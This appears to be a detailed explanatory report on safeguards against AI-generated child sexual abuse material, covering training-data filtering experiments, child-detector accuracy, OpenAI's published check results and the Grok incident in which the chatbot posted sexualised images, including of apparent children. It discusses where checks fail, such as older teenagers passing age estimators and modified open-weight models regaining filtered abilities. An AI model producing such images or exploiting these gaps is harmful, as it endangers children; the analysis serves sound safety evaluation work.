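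Creţu and colleagues chose to test the removal of children instead, because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". But a category that is easier to define may not be easier to detect. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, told Portnoff and Simpson that its software detects sexual content with about 95% accuracy and that its age-estimation tools generally do worse. Thorn did not check the companies' statements, and an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of images tested. The difference is plausible, though, because it is usually harder to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old than to recognise nudity.

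Stable Diffusion 2's developers left images with high scores for sexual content out of its training data, but other researchers later found that the model could still produce sexually explicit pictures. The most drastic option is to remove all images of people, though few customers would want a generator trained that way. Creţu and colleagues report that Nichol and colleagues trained a generator on a dataset without people and could not get it to produce a person of any age.

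### A test collection that includes drawings and backs of heads

A filter that removes images of children has to find nearly all of them, including images in which a face-based estimator can't measure age. A model can learn the shape of a child's body from a statue, a cartoon or a photograph taken from behind. Kireev and colleagues found five public datasets for testing child detectors. All five contained only pictures with faces, and none had captions.

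They therefore built their own dataset, Image-Caption Children in the Wild. They started with the 2.27 million pictures from Google's CC3M collection that were still online and used object-detection software to discard the 58% in which it found no people. Two of the researchers then labelled a random 10,000 of the remaining pictures and found a child in 1,675.

They marked any picture that more likely than not showed someone under 18, including drawings and pictures where the body was only partly visible. They did not look anyone up, so they could judge photographs and drawings the same way.

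The two labellers worked separately on the first 1,000 pictures, discussed their disagreements, and then did the same for the remainder. Some disagreements were about age, and others were oversights, such as one labeller missing a child in the background. The agreement score of about 0.98 is for the labels after these discussions.

The collection may also make detectors look slightly more accurate than they are. If the object-detection software missed a small or faint figure, the labellers never saw that picture, and a child detector would probably have missed the figure too.

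### What the first detectors missed

Kireev and colleagues tried a language model, DeepSeek-V3, on the captions and Amazon Rekognition on the faces. They got the best result by flagging a picture if either tool did, which found 75.3% of the pictures with children and had a false alarm rate of 8.2%.

The two methods only partly complemented each other. The caption check alone found 11.2% of the child images, Amazon's software alone found 29.4%, and both missed 24.7%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 19% (0.541 × 0.359), so each method was more likely to miss an image that the other had missed.

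The language model missed some captions that should have been easy to catch, such as "group of high school students standing by locker". Other missed captions contained no hint of a child, such as one about a whale on a beach where a child was standing. Amazon's software missed children who were facing away, too small in the frame or drawn. The caption check also wrongly flagged a pregnant woman's "baby bump" and a loft "with twins", which probably meant twin beds.

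Raising the age cut-off could not solve the problem. Amazon's software found no face in 15.5% of the child images, so its detection rate could not exceed 84.5%. To reach that rate, it had to flag 72.1% of the images without children.

### More than 20 methods compared

Creţu and colleagues, whose team included most of the same researchers, then compared more than 20 methods on the same collection and on 2,000 newly labelled pictures from LAION-Face. The table shows the method with the highest detection rate for each kind of evidence. LLaVA-7B is a small vision-language model that developers can run on their own hardware without paying a fee per image.

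| Dataset | Evidence | Best method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Seconds per image | Fee per million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% | 7.3 | $43 |
| CC3M | Image | LLaVA-7B | 87.9% | 10.9% | 0.16 | None |
| CC3M | Both | LLaVA-7B and a keyword list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 0.17 | None |
| LAION-Face | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 7.0 | $45 |
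| LAION-Face | Image | Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 0.52 | $1,000 |
| LAION-Face | Both | Amazon Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 7.5 | $1,045 |

DeepSeek-V3 did better on CC3M than in the earlier study, where it had found 45.9%, because the researchers now gave it a definition of a child and asked it to explain its reasoning before answering. Explaining its reasoning also made it slow.

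On CC3M, LLaVA-7B detected 89.8% of the images of children when given both the image and its caption, with a false alarm rate of 13.0%. Adding the keyword list raised detection by about four percentage points but nearly tripled the false alarm rate. The list was long, and the software matched its entries even inside other words, so "brat" flagged every caption containing "celebration".

Amazon's software detected 61% of the child images in CC3M and 86.1% in LAION-Face, mainly, it seems, because every picture in LAION-Face contains a detectable face. The specialised estimator MiVOLO found only 59.1% of the child images in LAION-Face, although it raised very few false alarms (1.3% to 1.5%). The LAION-Face figures are less certain than those for CC3M because the sample included only 237 pictures with children. With a sample that size, a measured detection rate of 92.4% could plausibly mean a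 true rate anywhere from 88% to 95%.

Caetano and colleagues reported a much better result, with a vision-language model detecting 99.0% of children. But they didn't count drawings, and they measured detection only on pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family". Creţu and colleagues argue that this makes the task easier. A buyer who sees a detection rate above 95% should ask which pictures the tester left out.

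The tested models are also no longer new. LLaVA dates from 2023 and DeepSeek-V3 from 2024. Current vision-language models may well find more children with fewer false alarms, but it is unclear whether a developer could afford to run one on billions of images.

### How many children a good filter leaves behind

Processing the 34.3 million pictures in LAION-Face with the best method would have cost more than $20,000 in fees and taken about eight years, at 7.5 seconds an image, if done one at a time. The researchers instead used LLaVA-7B with the keyword list, which took nine days on eight data-centre graphics processors.

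In the labelled sample, this filter found 207 of the 237 pictures with children and missed 30. The sample contained 1,985 pictures with agreed labels, so the estimated number of child images left in the full dataset is:

30 ÷ 1,985 × 34,325,695 = 518,776

That number comes from only 30 missed pictures, so the true figure could reasonably be between about 350,000 and 740,000.

The filter removed about 9.2 million pictures, or 26.7% of the dataset, but an estimated 5.6 million of them did not show a child. The share of pictures with children fell from 11.9% to about 2.1%, which still left about half a million pictures of children for a model to learn from. In CC3M, a smaller dataset, the filter left at least 9,800 images of children, about 0.6% of the remaining images.

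Commercial datasets are much larger than CC3M. If 7% of the images in a two-billion-image dataset show children, as in CC3M, a filter that detects 93.9% of them would miss about 8.5 million, and one that detects 99% would miss 1.4 million. Checking by hand would be more thorough, but the researchers labelled only 2,000 LAION-Face pictures because labelling even that many was costly.

A filter's effectiveness depends on whether the images it misses are enough for a model to learn from. Some research suggests that a generator needs a minimum number of examples before it can depict a concept or combine it with others. If so, an imperfect filter could still work if it leaves fewer examples than that minimum. The first of 15 unsolved problems listed in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) is whether partial cleaning can guarantee that a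 model won't be able to depict CSAM. A fixed minimum would be harder to stay below with a very large dataset, because the same detection rate leaves more examples in a larger collection.

### Training with and without the filter

Creţu and colleagues tested this directly by training image generators from scratch. For each of the two datasets, they trained one model on the full dataset and another on the filtered version. Both models in a pair used the same design, based on Stable Diffusion 1, with the same settings and starting values, so any differences between them should come from the filter.

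The researchers used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. "Child" was still the concept to remove, and "wearing glasses" replaced the sexual content. They considered glasses a suitable substitute partly because glasses can make it harder to recognise a person or tell whether the person is a child. People recruited online then rated how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, and estimated the age of the youngest person in it.

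Filtering clearly lowered the raters' confidence, by 2.4 points for the CC3M model and 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model, after the researchers adjusted for differences in style and quality. But the filtered models could still produce the stand-in, and needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of doing so at least once.

That number follows from the success rate of a single attempt. If the rate is *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 12 attempts required for CC3M imply that about 23% of single attempts succeeded, and the nine required for LAION-Face imply about 30%. A safeguard that lets through almost a quarter of attempts is weak without other safeguards.

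The children in the pictures also looked much older, with their average apparent age rising from 7.6 to 15.0 years for CC3M and from 7.4 to 15.4 for LAION-Face. The experiment doesn't separate two possible reasons. The filter, like most age estimators, may have missed more teenagers than small children, so the remaining examples were older. A model with few examples of children may also rely on what it has learned about adults.

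These results apply to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can modify it, and the researchers found that modification restored nearly all of the lost ability. They conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection. This casts doubt on Thorn's original advice, which was meant specifically for those models.

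To test whether a perfect filter would do better, the researchers took an existing version of Stable Diffusion and a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data could not have contained it. The unmodified model failed to draw the character in about 100 attempts, while a modified one succeeded. Perfect filtering might therefore protect a closed model well, but it would not protect an open-weight one, which users can modify. The result for closed models may not fully apply to children, because they resemble the adults in the training data far more than the character resembles anything in it.

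### The effect on playgrounds and mothers

A filter that removes images of children also removes everything else in those images. Creţu and colleagues used each model to generate 50 pictures of a playground, 50 of a mother and 50 of a woman, and had people rate the results.

The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at generating playgrounds. Every picture in that dataset contains a face, and most faces on playgrounds are children's, so the filter had probably removed most of the playground pictures. The CC3M model did not have this problem. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, and enough pictures of empty playgrounds seem to have remained after filtering.

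Mothers became easier to generate, perhaps because a picture of a mother without children is simpler to learn. Raters judged these mothers to be older than those from the unfiltered models. The filtered LAION-Face model also showed mothers and women more often as paintings or other artwork. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings, although they did not measure this. A filter that removes some kinds of mother more often than others changes what is typical in the model's output, and a larger dataset would not correct that.

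False alarms explain only part of these effects. The researchers trained further models with more selective filters. On LAION-Face, the more selective filter cut the false alarm rate from 18.1% to 7.8%, while the share of child images it detected fell from 87.3% to 86.1%. The mothers no longer looked significantly older, and the women no longer looked more like artwork. But on CC3M, a more selective filter produced new problems, including fewer recognisable playgrounds.

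A standard measure of overall image quality showed almost none of this, changing significantly in only two of the comparisons. Developers who rely on such a score could conclude that filtering had not harmed the model, so they should also test the subjects that usually appear alongside children. Thorn acknowledges that cleaning a dataset too heavily may reduce a model's other abilities.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

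The models were small by commercial standards. Each took about five days to train on four graphics processors, at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels. The researchers argue that this was sufficient because they were measuring the difference between paired models, which only requires recognisable pictures of children. They also expect filtering to be even less effective for larger models, because more images of children would remain in a larger dataset and a more capable model would make better use of them.

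This is plausible, but the experiment only weakly supports it. The larger dataset, LAION-Face, did need fewer attempts than CC3M, nine instead of 12. But LAION-Face also consists entirely of pictures with faces, and the filter caught a smaller share of the children in it. Either difference could explain the gap. Training on random halves and quarters of one dataset would better test the effect of size.

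Using children wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM is a more serious weakness. Glasses are common in ordinary photographs, and some of the children the filter missed were probably wearing them, so the filtered models may have seen a few examples of the combination they were supposed to generate without any. A dataset cleaned of CSAM would contain few or no examples of the real combination, so filtering might protect better against CSAM than against images of children wearing glasses. It might also protect less well, because pictures of people wearing glasses nearly always show a face, while abuse images often don't, and a young-looking body might be easier for a model to depict without one. This experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

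The definition of success was also generous, since a picture counted if a rater was even slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses. The people in the filtered models' successes looked about 15 on average, so some must have been people other raters would have taken for adults. A stricter definition would have made the filter look more effective.

The main comparison used one filter and removed only images of children, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed the sexual content instead, removed both, or used a much better detector. The researchers suggest finding out which pictures of children matter most. If a model learns little from a distant figure on a beach, a detector could miss that figure without much harm, and the 93.9% would understate the filter's practical value.

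The authorised testing that the UK now plans could eventually show whether results for glasses predict results for abuse material.

### Filtering as one layer among several

Filtering training data is usually proposed alongside other safeguards. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues for measures at several points, from training to distribution and use. Thorn (2025) describes the safety protocol it wrote with AISI as covering training, deployment, hosting and moderation. Creţu and colleagues say that they tested filtering in isolation, and that its value in combination with other defences remains to be studied.

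Even a modest reduction in the success rate can help a closed service, because each failed attempt gives the provider another chance to detect the abuse. If a prompt check flags only a third of abusive requests, it has a 33% chance of catching someone who succeeds on the first attempt, but a 97% chance of flagging at least one request from someone who needs nine. The real benefit would be smaller, because one person's requests tend to be similar, and a check that misses one will often miss the next.

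Thorn also expects filtering to make a model less likely to produce abusive material in response to an innocent request. The experiment did not test this, and the people it simulated were all trying to get a particular result. A filter that only slows down a determined person might still prevent many accidental results, because an ordinary user who wants a picture of an adult isn't trying to produce abusive material.

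Filtering out images of children also protects their privacy, whether or not it stops the model from generating CSAM. Audits have found photographs of identifiable children in public datasets. A filter that removes 87% of such photographs protects most of those children from having a model trained on their picture.

If filtering training data makes generated children look 15 instead of 7, it moves them closer to the ages at which output checks fail most often. The bell-curve estimator described earlier, with a standard deviation of 3.5 years and a cut-off of 18, wrongly passes as adults about 0.1% of faces that look 7 and about 20% of those that look 15. The filtered model would produce fewer pictures of children, but the output check would miss a larger share of them. A developer who filters training data should therefore test the output check on pictures from the filtered model before relying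 on it, since error rates measured on another generator's pictures may be far too low.

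## Checks in working image generators

A developer who filters children out of the training data still has to check each request, because the filtered model may be able to depict them anyway. OpenAI's checks are the best documented. Its system cards explain each product's safeguards and report how they performed in tests. A few tests measure how well one classifier recognises minors in uploads. Most measure how often all the checks together stop images that break any of the company's rules, including those on violence and hate, so the results show little about how well the checks detect minors.

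### What OpenAI checks before generation

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator that the company added to ChatGPT in March 2025. A request goes first to the chat model, which can refuse to start the generator. If the chat model does not refuse, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded picture and can block the request.

Uploads also go through hash matching and Thorn's classifier. OpenAI rejects confirmed hash matches, reports them to NCMEC and bans the account. Another classifier sorts uploads by whether they show a realistic child, only realistic adults, or no realistic person. At launch, OpenAI blocked all edits to realistic pictures of children, although users could still request an invented child in a text prompt. Such a rule avoids the need to determine the user's intent, but it also blocks harmless edits, such as a teenage actor's poster for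 a school play.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a newer generator. Classifiers first check the request, then a "safety reasoning model", trained to apply the company's rules to text and pictures, examines the prompt, the uploads and the finished image. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an additional check in the next version, which analyses the upload and the prompt together. This matters because an instruction that may be acceptable for a picture of an adult may not be acceptable when applied to a harmless family photograph.

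| Check | What it inspects | What it is meant to stop | Separate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Uploads | Known abuse images | None |
| Thorn's classifier | Uploads and finished pictures | New abuse images | None |
| Under-18 classifier (2025) | Uploads | Edits of realistic pictures of children | Detected 97% of children |
| Chat model's refusals (2025) | The user's request | Requests that break any rule | Cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% |
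| Prompt check (Images 2.0) | The prompt | Requests that break any rule | Detected 77.2% or 47.8%, depending on the mode |
| Joint analysis (Images 2.5) | Upload and prompt together | Harmful edits | None |

The figures in the table are from a test that OpenAI built from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to make the system fail. In the same test, the chat model's refusals raised the share of acceptable requests that the system refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, the refusals made hardly any difference. Wrong refusals rose from 0.4% to 0.7%, and unsafe results fell from 7.1% to 6.8%.

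A generator can respond to a flag by restricting the output instead of refusing the request. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers the company's second video generator, describes stricter limits on anything made from an upload that seems to show a minor. An adult who is wrongly flagged loses some creative freedom but can still use the generator, so the developer can set a wide age buffer. At launch, OpenAI also restricted uploads of realistic people and allowed no video uploads. Sora is no longer available, and *Sora*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes it in the past tense.

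### How well the upload check recognises minors

OpenAI based the 2025 classifier on one it had built for the first version of Sora. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports a test of that earlier classifier on 4,974 images. "Fictitious" images include cartoons, animations and sketches.

| Type of image | Images | Flagged as a child | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
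| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |

(The shares are calculated from the counts. OpenAI's own percentages for the two groups of adults don't match its counts and appear to have changed places.)

The classifier missed 34 realistic images of children, or 2.1%. OpenAI gives its precision as 81%, which understates how well it told children from adults. Only 43 of the 1,921 flags were for adults. Another 323 were for drawings of children, which OpenAI counted as false alarms because it allowed such drawings if they were non-sexual.

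For the same reason, this classifier offers little protection against sexual drawings of minors. It left 69% of the fictitious children unflagged, as OpenAI intended, so a different check has to detect sexual images of them. OpenAI used a separate classifier for sexual content involving minors but published no error rate for it.

OpenAI tested the 2025 version on nearly 4,000 images, including 1,113 of realistic children and 919 of realistic adults. It detected 97% of the children and missed about 33. Its precision was 80%, so about 270 of its roughly 1,350 flags were wrong.

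Most of the wrong flags were for adults. The classifier labelled only 77.6% of the realistic adults as adults and failed to detect only about 1% of realistic people, so it must have labelled about a fifth of the realistic adults as children. OpenAI expected some of these errors because it had tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children.

The earlier classifier had flagged only 2.6% of realistic adults and detected slightly more of the children. A classifier that flags more adults should also detect more children, so the second test probably used harder pictures, perhaps with more young-looking adults and older teenagers. OpenAI doesn't describe the pictures in enough detail to tell, and the results don't establish that the newer classifier was worse.

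The biggest gap in both tests is the lack of results by age. If the 1,113 children had been spread evenly over ages 0 to 17, about 62 would have been 17. All 33 misses could have come from that group, which would mean the classifier missed more than half of the 17-year-olds while detecting 97% of children overall. The real miss rate at that age is probably lower, but the published results don't rule out one this high.

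OpenAI also did not publish results by race or sex. It acknowledges in the 2024 card that age-prediction models may systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups. Underestimating age mostly blocks adults, but overestimating it lets minors through, and NIST found large differences between groups in how often age estimators make that second error.

### What input checks cannot prevent

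Even a perfect input check can miss minors in the resulting picture because it examines only the request. A request for an adult on a crowded beach may produce children in the background, and an edit may make an adult look like a minor.

According to OpenAI, outside testers showed before the first Sora was released that the system needed stronger classifiers to stop people from turning harmless uploads into prohibited content.

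The card for Images 2.0 gives the clearest measurement of what an output check adds. OpenAI generated pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, without letting the checks intervene. An automated grader identified which pictures broke the rules, using the consensus of ten judgments. OpenAI then determined which of those pictures each check would have stopped. In "thinking" mode, the model reasons and can use tools such as web search before it draws.

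| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Prompt check alone would stop | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Image check alone would stop | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| At least one would stop | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Neither would stop | 3.9% (27 pictures) | 12.5% (58 pictures) |

The image check would have stopped 129 pictures in standard mode and 184 in thinking mode that the prompt check missed. The prompt check did much worse in thinking mode, probably because the model had already turned many obviously harmful requests into safe pictures, so the violating pictures that remained came from prompts that were harder to recognise.

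The two checks complemented each other well. In standard mode, 27 pictures got past both checks, and in thinking mode, 58 did. These numbers are only slightly higher than the roughly 20 and 56 expected if the checks' misses had been independent. This result is much better than the one Kireev and colleagues got from combining a caption check with a face-based age estimator.

This result may not carry over to minors. These pictures broke many different rules, and a prompt's wording usually reveals a request for gore or hateful symbols but much less about whether an invented adult will look 17. The grader, which is also software, could have made the checks look more accurate than they are. If it shares a weakness with the safety reasoning model, an unsafe picture that both miss is counted as safe and left out of the calculation.

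OpenAI's main result is that 99.1% of outputs in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode were safe. These figures are almost identical because they include all the pictures that broke no rule. The share of violating pictures that the checks let through is a better measure of the checks, and it was 3.9% in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode.

An output check can miss minors because it estimates age from appearance. A real 17-year-old who looks 22 in an upload will probably look 22 in the edited picture too, and will pass both the upload check and the output check. Detecting this case requires other evidence, such as a prompt that mentions a sixteenth birthday. The output check also has every weakness that age estimators have on synthetic faces.

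### The missing row for minors

OpenAI reports results for Images 2.5 in nine categories of prohibited content. One covers sexual content and another "abuse", but none covers minors. In the sexual category, the larger of the two Images 2.5 models showed the user an unsafe picture for 0.52% of the test prompts, compared with 1.04% for the smaller model and 2.07% for Images 2.0.

The apparent steady progress in those percentages rests on very few pictures. The percentages are consistent with one, two and four unsafe pictures respectively from a set of 193 prompts. With one failure in 193, the true rate for prompts like these could be almost 3%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in how often unsafe pictures were shown was statistically significant.

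OpenAI writes in its cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 that it runs several evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors", but it publishes no results from them in either card. This is partly for legal reasons, since a test that succeeded in producing CSAM would be a crime. But OpenAI did report in 2024 and 2025 how often its software recognised ordinary pictures of children, and it could have repeated that test for the newer systems. For Sora 2, OpenAI reports that its checks stopped 96% to 98% of unsafe output involving adult nudity, but it gives no matching figure for minors.

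OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, which has a separate card on the company's safety documents page, *Deployment safety*. The card covers safeguards and evaluations and is a good starting point for buyers. The page also lists a card for OpenAI's CSAM classifier, which does report error rates on abuse images, but only for the classifier and not for a whole image generator.

Small error rates matter at large scale. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. The failure rates above don't apply to all of these images, because they were measured on prompts designed to cause trouble. But if, hypothetically, one image in a million would show a sexualised minor without checks, that would be 4,000 a week. Checks that stopped 96.1% of them would let through about 160, and checks that stopped 87.5% would let through 500.

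### What other developers disclose

Comparable figures for other companies' generators are hard to find. McDowell writes that Runway's staff manually review everything its checks flag and that the company sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025, but gives no error rates. Error rates can't be inferred from the number of reports, because a low number could mean that few people tried to misuse the service or that the checks missed most of those who did. A high number is also hard to interpret, as Amazon's million mistaken reports show.

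XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation of general safety, reports a safe rate of 52% for Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro and 40% for its rival Seedream 4.5 on the T2ISafety test prompts. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's 99% because the prompts and grading were different, and the test did not measure the recognition of minors.

XSafeAI also found that Google's model tended to alter risky prompts to make the pictures safer, while Seedream either blocked a request or let it through. Altering prompts could in principle help with age, since a developer could add an adult age whenever the user leaves it out. But generators follow a requested age only loosely, so the developer would still need to check the output.

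Developers of open-weight models can publish a safety filter alongside the model, but they can't make sure that anyone runs it, and they never see the prompts or pictures. They can still usefully disclose how they filtered the training data and how often the model produces harmful pictures without the filter.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, measured the second of these for seven open models, using prompts for sexual, violent, hateful and other unsafe pictures. To find a classifier they could trust, they first tested three against human labels for 400 generated images. Two people labelled the images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion.

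| Classifier | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 59.0% |
| Unsafe Diffusion, from earlier research | 73.5% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 89.2% |

With 400 images, each figure has a margin of error of three to five percentage points, so the ranking is secure. But agreement is the same measure as accuracy, so it doesn't separate misses from false alarms. None of the classifiers had to judge anyone's age. The best of them, OpenAI's general moderation service, checks for sexual content involving minors only in text. A developer who adopts it still needs another way to recognise a child in a picture.

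Leng and colleagues also tested adding a filter to an open model's output. On one small set of prompts, the share of unsafe pictures from ByteDance's model Bagel fell from 47.3% to 26.7%, which is still more than half the original share.

In their study, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored as safer than most of the other models, partly because it often failed to follow complicated prompts. In a sample of such prompts, 80% of its pictures were garbled, and the moderation service rated nearly all the garbled pictures in the experiment as safe. A generator can therefore score as safe because it produces poor images, and its safety score may get worse when its developer improves it.

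### Counting the Grok images

The largest public test of a generator's safeguards was unplanned. It involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that can create and edit pictures and post them on X, Musk's social network. Outsiders could count the pictures because they were public.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that the period ran from 29 December 2025, when the feature was launched, to 8 January. CCDH judged 12,995 of the sampled images to be sexualised and 101 of those to show children. Scaling these counts up to all the images gives about 3 million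 sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

The sampling was sound. With 101 cases, chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 at 95% confidence. Judging age adds more uncertainty. CCDH labels this group "likely" children in the results reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and its spokesperson told South West Londoner, in *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, that the images "appear to depict children". The count therefore measures apparent age. Each image in the sample represents about 230 on X, so if 20 of the 101 showed young-looking adults, the estimate would fall by about 4,600.

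MLex describes the classification as AI-assisted, while the CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed". Both could be true if people reviewed only the images that software had picked out. Reviewers could then remove false alarms but would not see any children the software had missed. Software tends to miss older teenagers, so the count may be too low for them.

"Sexualised" also covers more than CSAM. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes an edit that put a child in a bikini, using a selfie she had taken before school. Such an image may be abusive without meeting every country's definition of CSAM, so it would be wrong to count all 23,000 images in the estimate as CSAM. Hash matching would not have stopped the edit, but an upload check like OpenAI's might have recognised that the selfie showed a child and blocked it.

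*The New York Times* made a separate count, and the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published the newspaper's article among its hearing documents, with a description of the method. The newspaper used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January and a second to classify whether the images were sexual. Journalists checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. This broadly supports CCDH's finding that sexualised images were very common, but it does not test CCDH's figure for children. The count of women could even include 17-year-olds who looked like adults.

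### What the Grok counts reveal about the checks

CCDH's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, about 0.5% of the total. The miss rate of Grok's safeguards can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody outside the company knows how many requests they blocked. The safeguards could have blocked 1,000 such requests for every 101 that got through, which would mean they stopped 91%, or they could have blocked none.

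Afterwards, X limited image generation through Grok to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, Holyrood reports. The second change suggests that X had previously allowed at least some of these edits. If so, part of the failure was due to X's rules rather than the software's ability to recognise minors.

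A service that allows revealing edits of adults but forbids them for minors relies on its age check, so any teenager the check mistakes for an adult is unprotected. A ban on such edits of any real person protects teenagers even when the age check is wrong, as long as the software recognises the kind of edit. Both counts end before 14 January, so they can't show how well the new rule worked.

Removal was also slow. Of the 101 images, 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on 15 January. Engadget adds that images stayed available at their direct web addresses even after the posts were removed. A better check before generation would have made these failures after publication matter less.

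In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation after reports that Grok had produced sexualised deepfakes of adults and minors, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October, nine months after X had restricted the feature. The same update discusses X's report on its handling of user complaints. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* notes that X had become quicker at reviewing these complaints, but they concern hate and terror content, so the improvement is not evidence that Grok's image checks have got better.

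### What incident reports can and cannot show

Grok is a single, conspicuous case. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They took most of the incidents from a monitor run by the OECD and assigned each incident one main cause.

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
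|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The researchers conclude that testing models is necessary but not enough to predict most of the documented harm. This conclusion needs some care when applied to image generators, because the collection covers every kind of AI, including companion chatbots, voice assistants and a school security system that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation were the main harm to the child in 447 incidents, about a third of the total.

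Better detection might prevent more incidents than the small share attributed to technical failure, because the researchers recorded only the most immediate cause of each incident. In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nude images of their classmates from ordinary photographs. The researchers list the cause as malicious use. They mention the app's lack of restrictions on depicting identifiable minors as a contributing factor but don't include it in the totals. A working check on uploads might still have prevented the images, and the researchers recommend restrictions at the point of generation.

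Two team members coded the incidents independently, and the researchers measured their agreement on a random sample of 150. Agreement on the cause was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, which Jiao and colleagues consider good enough only for provisional conclusions. The coders disagreed most when separating breaches of social norms from breaches of regulation, or improper use from malicious use. Each of those pairs falls within a single row of the table, so the four totals are probably more reliable than the finer categories beneath them.

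Press coverage also shaped the collection. Journalists and courts notice a school scandal or a lawsuit, but a safeguard that works produces no incident to report. The researchers warn that their counts measure what the public hears about, not how often harm occurs. They also list uncertain ages among the study's weaknesses and note that incidents on the same platform aren't independent. A wave of reports about one product can make its failure look typical.

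An incident report also rarely shows which safeguard failed. A sexualised picture of a teenager could mean that the prompt check missed a stated age, that the upload check misclassified the teenager as an adult, that the output check never ran, or that every check worked and the company's rules allowed the picture. Each cause needs a different fix. The company can usually tell them apart if it has kept each check's scores for the request. A regulator investigating a case like Grok would learn more from those records and the number of requests the checks refused than from another count of the pictures that got through.
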